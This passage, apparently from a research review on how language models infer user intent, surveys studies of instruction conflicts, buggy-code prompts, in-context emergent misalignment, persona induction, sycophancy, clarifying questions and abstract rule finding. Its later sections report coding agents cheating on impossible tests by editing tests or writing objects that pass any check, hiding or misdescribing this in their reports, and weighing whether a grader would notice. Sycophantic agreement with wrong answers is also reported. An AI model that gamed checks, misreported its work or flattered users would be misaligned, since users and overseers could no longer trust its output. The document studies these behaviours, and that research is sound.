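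This fits a reasonable reading in which two statements in one message form a single request, but a later message can correct an earlier one. Results from Qwen3 models also fit this reading. The later instruction had less of an advantage when both instructions came before the task, and Laddha and colleagues suggest that a line after the task reads as a correction to it.

The speaker's role mattered less than developers might hope. Chat models receive a system message in which the company running a service sets its policy, and many developers intend that policy to outrank later instructions. When the policy opened the conversation, Qwen3 models followed it in only 6% to 17% of conflicts with later instructions, and Qwen3.5 models in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank the system message first, followed it in 63% and 76% of conflicts. Qwen3 models followed the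 policy more often, by 20 to 48 percentage points, when it came after the competing instruction, so recency could well account for part of the effect of planted replies.

Model size had no consistent effect on which instruction won. In Qwen3 models with thinking off, the later instruction's share rose from 79% at 0.6 billion parameters to 89% at 14 billion, but in the Qwen3.5 family it went up and down. Larger models did better when the prompt included a rule for settling the conflict. Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions in some prompts and told the model that the lower number had priority. With thinking on, the smallest Qwen3.5 model followed this rule 54% of the time, the 4-billion-parameter model 88%, and the three largest between 94% and 99%.

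Without such a rule, a person given two incompatible instructions would often ask which one to follow, or at least mention the problem. By a keyword count, no model did either in more than 3% of the replies in which it followed one of two conflicting instructions.

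## When does following the prompt more closely work against the user?

A prompt can reveal things about its author that the author doesn't want the model to act on. For example, careless code suggests a careless programmer, so a model that predicts text well will continue it with more careless code, even though the programmer would rather have code that works.

### Bugs that lead to more bugs

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found this behaviour in Codex, a family of GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters that OpenAI further trained on Python code from GitHub. Their benchmark, HumanEval, gives the model a description of a short function and tests the code it writes. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote solutions that usually ran but gave wrong answers because of subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors. They then put three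 solved problems before each new one, with either correct or buggy solutions.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size, though McKenzie and colleagues point out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. Adding a comment that told the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no solved problems in the prompt than with correctly solved ones.

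The Bayesian account predicts this pattern. Suppose half the code in the training data comes from careful programmers, who put a bug in 10% of their functions, and half from careless ones, who put a bug in 50%. With no other evidence, a model that predicts code well should write a buggy function 30% of the time. If the prompt contains three correct functions, the author is probably careful and the rate falls to 16%. If it contains three buggy ones, the author is almost certainly careless and the rate rises to 50%. A model that couldn't recognize the bugs would stay at 30% in every case and show no gap.

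An assistant could make the same inference about the author and use it to help, by pointing out the bugs or checking its own code more carefully. The user's mistakes should not raise the assistant's error rate.

Chen and colleagues classify the result as misalignment rather than a lack of skill. They define a model as misaligned if it could produce the output the user prefers, and could tell that the user prefers it, but produces a different one. Codex did better after correct solutions, which shows that it could write better code. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because they only assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognize the instruction. They thought it unlikely that buggy code confused the model much by being unfamiliar, since GitHub contains plenty of code with similar bugs.

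The gap may grow with model size partly because small models solve few problems to begin with, so their scores can't fall far. With one attempt per problem and no solved examples, the 12-million-parameter Codex solved 2% of HumanEval and the 12-billion-parameter version solved 28.8%.

Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, as models grew. Later work on code mostly addresses other questions. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that larger models generally write more correct code, and that bugs in generated code often resemble human ones. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) reports that code models tend to reproduce bugs rather than their fixes, with little difference between the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2. But that study related the models' preferences to code seen in training, not to bugs in the prompt. Nam and colleagues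 found that assistants did worse on coding problems after a wrong answer in the conversation. This suggests that newer assistants still have a similar weakness, though it doesn't show how size affects it.

Several remedies that Chen and colleagues propose would change what the model predicts. Developers could, for instance, label the training code by quality and put the "high quality" label in every prompt. In the example above, this label would be strong evidence of a careful author and could outweigh a few bugs. Training on human feedback would instead reward correct code directly.

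### Harmful examples from one field

Sometimes a model generalizes from its examples much more broadly than the user could have expected. Researchers first saw this in fine-tuning, where training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that, in a survey registered before the experiments, experts failed to predict it.

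Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. They gave models from four families 16 harmful examples from a narrow field and then asked unrelated questions. Between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the field, and larger models were usually more susceptible.

Sixteen pieces of bad medical advice fit both a speaker who is bad at medicine and one who gives harmful advice about everything. Nothing in the prompt favours the broader reading, so a model that adopts it must be relying on its prior. Even in the worst case, about three quarters of the answers were not misaligned, so the models mostly did not generalize that broadly.

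Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context. To test this, they instructed models to prioritize one or the other. Prioritizing safety lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and prioritizing the context raised it. I find the increase more informative, because telling a model to be safe should reduce harmful answers whatever their cause. The increase suggests that the models could already identify the harmful pattern in the context but had been following it less than they could.

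One explanation for the effect of size uses the finding in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models can learn to be harmful in only one field, but that being harmful in general is a more stable and efficient solution. If larger models are better at finding efficient solutions, they might generalize more broadly from the same examples. However, the finding comes from fine-tuning, and prompting may not work the same way.

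### Harmless facts that suggest a character

The examples need not be harmful themselves. In the 2026 blog post *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical questions with answers that were true of Adolf Hitler. Each answer was harmless alone, such as one about being born in Austria near the German border. They then asked the model for details such as its name and year of birth, and separately asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged the answers.

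With about six facts in the prompt, Llama identified itself as Hitler half the time, and with 15 it did so almost always. The rise followed the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts. On five unrelated questions, the average alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100. Another passage in the post gives a score of only 20 to 30 with 32 facts, and the post does not explain the discrepancy. On a set of 38 questions, many of which had little to do with the persona, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

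Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, was more resistant than Llama, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, was the most resistant of the three. These differences can't be attributed to size, because the models come from different developers and the two larger ones use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. The effect also depended on which character the model was led to adopt. GPT-4.1 was less affected than Llama by the facts about Hitler, but a single example made it answer as the killer from the film *The Terminator* about 44% of the time.

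The method failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples, although earlier work had produced broad changes by fine-tuning on such lists. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only evoke a character that is already well represented in the pretraining data. The Bayesian account has a similar limit, since it applies only to tasks the model already knows.

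It is less clear that the model has misread the user. A reader who repeated some of the experiments found that Llama sometimes described the questions as an attempt to build a profile of someone. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing. They call the effect "largely role-play" and say that models realize the user wants them to adopt a persona, then try to work out which one.

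Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, support this interpretation. They used the same method with 15 historical characters and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. Examples in the prompt made Llama 3.3 70B speak in character, but the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs barely moved towards those of true statements. Fine-tuning that produced emergent misalignment moved the scores for some false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, much further. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may be detecting how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. They also did not test prompts like Afonin and colleagues', so their results don't show whether those harmful answers were role-play.

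Someone who writes ten answers in a character's voice may well want the model to write an eleventh. Someone who pastes in an interview and then asks their own question wants an ordinary answer, but the two prompts could look almost the same. A model that is quick to recognize the character will serve the first user better and the second worse.

### Repeating the user's opinion

A user's opinion can have the same effect as a pattern in the examples. If someone asks a factual question and adds a guess, the guess is some evidence about the answer, but the person presumably wants to know whether it is wrong. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy.

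According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that larger models more often repeated the answer that the user in a dialogue preferred. This could reflect better inference, since a model has to work out what someone believes before it can echo the belief. The questions were about matters of opinion, such as politics, so agreeing with the user could not count as a factual mistake.

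On questions with a definite answer, newer evidence points the other way. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open, instruction-tuned models about 42,000 factual questions, each with no opinion, with a correct suggestion from the user and with an incorrect one. They phrased the suggestions in 21 ways. Their main measure covers only questions that the model answered correctly on its own:

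sycophancy rate = right answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion / right answers given without a suggestion

This rate fell as models grew, mostly between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and then levelled off. Every model was still less accurate after a wrong suggestion than after no suggestion. In most families, larger models were also more likely to correct a wrong answer when the user suggested the right one, so they had become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones rather than simply ignoring users.

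Knowledge probably accounts for much of this. After a wrong suggestion, the models in the study gave up a right answer 47% of the time on science questions that none of three reference models could answer, and 11% of the time on questions that all three could. Larger models recall more facts reliably, so wrong suggestions are less likely to change their answers. That resistance doesn't show that they are better at inferring what the user wants.

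Accuracy fell most when the user wrote "We think the answer is X" and asked "What do we think the answer is?" With wrong suggestions, this phrasing lowered average accuracy to 28%, 29 points below the level with no suggestion. The next most harmful phrasing, which attributed the wrong answer to an expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points. Taken literally, the first question asks what "we" think, so X is a correct answer even when it is factually wrong. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task. Here too, following the prompt closely can produce an answer that is little use to the person asking.

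In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a study of sycophancy, models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) provides the most extensive recent evidence on matters of taste. Parikh tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. He compared the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and asked about both options each time, so that a model's own preference would cancel out. The table shows how many percentage points the second wording added to the rate of agreement.

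| Family | Early release | Change in agreement | Recent release | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.5 Turbo | +4 | 6.1 Sol | −28 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku | +7 | Sonnet 5.5 | −39 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro | +4 | 3.8 Flash | −9 |
| Grok | 4.20 | +5 | 4.7 | −3 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B | +16 | 3.8 2.4T | −5 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0 | v4 Pro | +4 |

In five of the six families, the newer model agreed less when the user pressed for agreement. Most of the early models' figures are too small to distinguish from zero, but release order predicted the change across the 59 models in these families. However, the trend largely disappeared when the neutral question named both options or asked only whether to go with Luna.

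The newer models still deferred to users. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most strongly. Both wordings reveal the same preference, so Parikh concludes that the models respond to the form of the request. When the question is about a cat's name, agreeing may also be the kindest answer, and it may be all the user wants.

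Parikh can't separate the effect of size from those of release date or general ability, because the sizes of the closed models are unknown. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 resisted "right?" more than the much larger version in the table, by 16 points to 5, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

Post-training can make a model agree more with the user without any change in its size. Parikh tested four open models at successive stages of post-training, and all four came to agree more with a preference the user had stated. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, the sharpest rise came from training on pairs of better and worse responses, which increased the effect of the stated preference from 19 to 42 points. The same stage had made OLMo better at keeping to an instruction in Camassa and Shiller's planted-reply tests. Training a model to respond to what users say can apparently strengthen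 both its agreement with them and its ability to keep to instructions.

Longer conversations may add to the problem. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that including material from a user's earlier interactions raised agreement in every model tested except GPT 5.1. For some models, invented conversations unrelated to the user raised it by a similar amount, so the increase may not have come from anything the models learned about the person.

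## Have larger models been tested for inferring intent rather than copying a pattern?

To fit the examples in a prompt, a model needs only a rule that produces their labels. To infer what someone wants, it also needs some picture of the person who wrote the prompt, who had a purpose and may have made mistakes. Bayes' rule can take this person into account:

P(intention | prompt) ∝ P(intention) × P(this person would write this prompt | intention)

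The likelihood now covers everything that can happen between wanting something and writing it down, including slips and careless wording.

Suppose a prompt contains ten film reviews, nine with correct labels and one with a flipped label. As before, 99% of people want ordinary sentiment labels, 1% want them swapped, and everyone mislabels 5% of reviews. Each correct label multiplies the odds that the writer wants ordinary labels by 19, and the flipped one divides them by 19, so the ten examples together multiply the odds by 19⁸, or about 17 billion. The flipped label is almost certainly a mistake. A program that only predicts text might still reproduce the writer's error rate and mislabel one new review in every ten or twenty, even though the writer wants no mistakes.

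Now suppose all ten labels are flipped. Ten separate mistakes are very unlikely, but the writer may have swapped the two label names by accident, as in the earlier spreadsheet example. If 1% of the people who want ordinary labels do this, there are about as many of them as there are people who want swapped labels. Ninety more flipped reviews wouldn't show which kind of writer this is, because both kinds would produce them. A sensible assistant would ask which labels the writer wants, or would label the reviews one way and mention that the names may have been swapped by accident.

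A model that infers intentions should therefore discount an isolated mistake, prefer a rule that a person might plausibly have in mind to one that fits by accident, and ask for clarification when the likely intentions call for different answers. The flipped-label experiments hardly test any of this. They scored only which label the model chose, so a model that asked about the labels would have received no credit.

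### Does one mistaken example mislead models?

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) put one wrong example among several correct ones. They chose two tasks that models could not do without examples. In one, the prompt contains equations such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and the model has to work out whether the question mark means plus, minus or times. In the other, invented words stand for colours and objects. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion.

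When one of four to eight examples was wrong, such as "7 ? 2 = 5" in a list of additions, accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. It fell even when seven examples were right and only one was wrong. At a 5% error rate, those eight examples are more than 40 million times as likely under the majority's rule as under the other rule, and any learner that expects examples to be right more often than wrong should follow the majority.

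When the wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer followed the planted operator 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Only two wrong operators were possible, so random choices between them would have matched the planted one about half the time. The example clearly misled the models, but it doesn't explain every error.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. The models wrote out their reasoning within a limit of 2,048 tokens, and if the scoring program found no marked answer, it could use the last number in the response instead. A model that reached the limit while still reasoning about the odd example could therefore have been marked wrong.

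Jiao and colleagues also found traces of both rules in the models' early and middle layers, with a preference between them forming only in the late layers. In one set of measurements, the right rule ended with a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one with 0.22. The right rule was therefore less than twice as probable, although the right examples outnumbered the wrong one three to one. The harm also depended on the wrong example's position in the list.

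The drop appeared at every size tested, but testing four models with at most 8 billion parameters isn't enough to establish a trend. Not all experiments find such fragility. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), accuracy barely changed until more than 40% of the examples were wrong, though mistakes near the end of the prompt reduced accuracy more than earlier ones.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on the kind of mistake. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 30% of the pool from which a model's examples came was mislabelled. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points when the wrong labels were random and by 7.0 when they came from the categories most similar to the right one. People tend to confuse similar categories, so a model that represents human labellers well should predict mistakes of this second kind, which are also the hardest to notice.

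Coping well with mistakes would not show that a model infers intentions, because any statistical method that tolerates noise can follow a nine-to-one majority without representing a person. This test is therefore more informative when a model fails it.

### Do models ask when a request is unclear?

Asking a good clarifying question is harder to explain as copying a pattern. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures a question's value by how far the exchange shifts probability towards the user's true goal. If ten demonstrations had flipped labels, asking whether the swap was deliberate would turn roughly even odds into near certainty, while asking which films the user likes would leave the odds unchanged.

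In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 real reports of software problems. They had GPT-4o shorten each report to remove important details, then gave the task to a model working as a coding agent. The agent could question a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o, who had the full report.

The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt mentioned asking. The researchers then mixed full and shortened reports and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. In the neutral prompt, they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest, they told it that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked.

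| Model | Neutral prompt, details missing | Neutral prompt, full report | Strong prompt, details missing | Strong prompt, full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

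A useful assistant asks questions often in the first and third columns and rarely in the other two. When strongly encouraged to ask, only Claude Sonnet 4 came close to this pattern. Llama asked nearly every time, whether or not anything was missing, and Qwen3 Coder never asked.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues included Haiku 3.5 to study the effect of size, because they understood it to be trained similarly to Sonnet 3.5 but with far fewer parameters. Sonnet detected missing details much more often than Haiku. But Qwen3 Coder, with 480 billion parameters, failed completely, although it solves fully described problems about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Size and programming skill are evidently not enough to make a model ask for missing details.

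Even the best results may overstate the models' ability to infer intent. The shortened reports look different from the full ones, so an agent could do well by asking questions whenever a report was brief, without working out what the user had left out. Haiku followed the same three-question template regardless of the report, whereas the Sonnet models searched the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find.

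In a separate test, the agents had to ask questions before solving the problems. All six solved significantly more problems than they did from the shortened reports alone, with gains of up to 74%. Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 both reached about 80% of the success they had with full reports, so the smaller model used the answers as well as the larger one did. The researchers found no direct link between the number of parameters and the ability to use the answers.

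More recent agents still ask few clarifying questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, they were on average nearly halfway through the work. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test of ten models in which all of them asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on.

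Training seems to help more than size does. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that were only prompted either asked for clarification on every query or asked vague questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two rewards. One depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the right answer, and the other on whether the query had been ambiguous. The trained model outperformed the best competing system, which used a larger model.

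### Do models find the rule that the designer meant?

Examples often fit an accidental rule as well as the intended one. In AmbiBench both rules were equally natural, but in most real prompts a person is much more likely to have meant one than the other. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied such cases with ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The designers built the puzzles around simple ideas, such as "inside and outside".

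OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 received the grids as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. They had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. The researchers classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples but gave the wrong grid for the test item. The colour numbers are arbitrary codes, so a designer is unlikely to build a puzzle on them. In another puzzle, where the intended rule was "take the middle colour", Claude gave a complicated rule about the frequency and order of the numbers and happened to get the right grid.

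When it could run Python code, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Gemini's share was also about 27%. Claude solved the fewest puzzles of the three models but had the lowest share of unintended or wrong rules among them, about 19%.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because people saw pictures and so could not have thought of rules about colour numbers. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct grids. A model's stated rule may differ from the process that produced its answer, although the two agreed in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

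The sizes of these models are unpublished, but *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on 1,600 new puzzles of the same kind, each with three examples and ten test grids. Accuracy rose with size in every family it compared: from 33% to 63% between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models, from 28% to 45% between the 20- and 120-billion GPT-OSS models, and from 4% to 11% between the 8- and 32-billion Qwen3 models. The 9-billion Qwen3.5 model was still three times as accurate as the 32-billion Qwen3 model.

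The best model solved at least one test grid in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If its errors had been spread evenly over all the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles, so it must have handled some puzzles reliably and others only in part. Either an accidental rule that works on some grids or a correct rule that is hard to apply would produce this result. Mondorf and colleagues scored only the grids, so the improvement with size doesn't show how often larger models found the intended rule.

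More examples can eliminate rules that fit only by chance. The researchers also trained an 18-million-parameter network from scratch on the puzzles' examples. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of cases with three examples per puzzle and in 58% with 24.

### Knowing the intended task and doing it

A model can identify the intended task and still fail to do it. When Beger and colleagues showed the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. These failures look like a lack of skill, since the models had trouble even reading a grid's size from a picture. A model that can do the intended task but does something else is more worrying.

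Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, used programming tasks to detect this, each with a description and a set of tests that check whether the code works. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the description, so that no solution that followed the description could pass them all. Their standard instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass it. They counted any run that passed all the tests as cheating.

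On tasks drawn from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when the researchers changed one expected result, and 54% of the time when they added a second, contradictory check. In one case it wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, so two incompatible checks both passed. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions also forbade. Cheating was much rarer on self-contained programming puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time when one expected result was changed.

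Models that scored higher on the original tasks generally cheated more. This is a comparison by score rather than size, which is unpublished for most of the models. Within the Claude family, however, the newer and more capable Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The measure counts only successful cheating, so a weak model that tried to get round a test and failed would be recorded as not cheating. This could account for some of the trend.

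Wording had a large effect in some settings. On the programming puzzles with contradictory checks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser instruction and 1% of the time under the strict one. The loosest wording told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so passing the tests was a defensible reading. The strict wording rules out that reading, but on the real software projects it reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model end the task by calling for human help reduced it to 9%. That option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

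Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, examined whether models recognised a conflict between a task's description and its tests, using 20 small tasks in which one test out of five contradicted the description. Two AI models read the transcripts of 467 runs in which an agent had cheated. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself been the agent in 103 of those runs. In 97% of the runs, both judged that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning, and in 34% that it had called its own solution a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

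A model can recognise a conflict without knowing which side the user would take. The instructions said to follow the description, but also that the task would be accepted only if all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added that the description took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, cheating stopped in all 280 runs. Much of the original cheating may therefore have come from doubt about the user's priorities.

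In 34% of the cheating runs, the agent recognised the conflict, but its final report either didn't mention it or misdescribed the code. Doubt about which side the user would take doesn't explain this, because an unsure assistant should at least mention the problem. Kimi K3 at least partly disclosed what it had done every time, while Gemini 3.6 Flash concealed it in 98 of 120 runs.

The most recent results suggest this behaviour can change quickly. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) tested 44 models from six families on the same 20 tasks, without the clarifying sentence. The models cheated in 64% of 2,640 runs, but several families improved sharply from July 2026.

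| Family | Earlier model | Cheated | Later model | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 5 | 80% | Opus 5 | 2% |
| GPT | 5.6 Sol | 97% | 6.1 Sol | 0% |
| Gemini | 3.8 Flash | 67% | 4 Argon | 13% |
| Qwen | 3.7 Plus | 68% | 3.8 Max | 17% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (April) | 67% | V4.1 Flash | 43% |
| Kimi | K3 | 95% | K3.1 Pro | 90% |

Better programming ability can't explain the improvement, because about 99% of the solutions passed the four valid tests whether or not the agent had cheated. Model size doesn't explain it either. Among the Claude 4.5 models, the small Haiku cheated in 52% of runs, the mid-sized Sonnet in 77% and the large Opus in 55%, while in the 5.5 generation all three sizes cheated in none. In the Gemini 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model cheated in 95% of runs, compared with 58% for Flash.

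Ozer and colleagues can't say what the developers changed. ImpossibleBench had been public since October 2025, so some developers may have trained their models on similar tasks. If so, the low rates might not hold for other conflicts between what a user wants and what a program checks.

### The goals that training instils

Better inference from prompts can close only part of this gap. One way to see why is to imagine that a model gives each possible action a score:

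score(action) = Σ P(intention | prompt) × V(action, intention)

The sum runs over everything the user might intend, and V is how strongly training has reinforced that action for a user with that intention. Real models need not compute anything like this, but the formula separates two things that training affects, the probabilities and V. Better inference makes the probabilities more accurate. But if training has reinforced passing the tests whatever the user intended, V is the same for every intention, so the probabilities drop out of the formula and improving them doesn't change the result.

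Training could easily have this effect. In most programming tasks, code that does what the user wants also passes the tests, so rewarding one rewards the other. A prompt whose examples fit two tasks is ambiguous in the same way, but a user can fix the prompt by adding an example. The user of a finished model can't add the training cases that would have separated the two goals, and can only hope that a clear instruction will be enough, as it was in Ozer and Nti's small tasks.

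Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires correct feedback in training. If developers also rewarded models for getting round faulty tests, the feedback was wrong, and the behaviour would be reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Outsiders can't tell which happened in these models. In both cases, the problem lies in what training reinforced, so reading the prompt more accurately would not remove it.

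A better understanding of the user could even make such behaviour harder to catch. In 35% of the cheating runs that Ozer and Nti examined, the agent considered in its reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.
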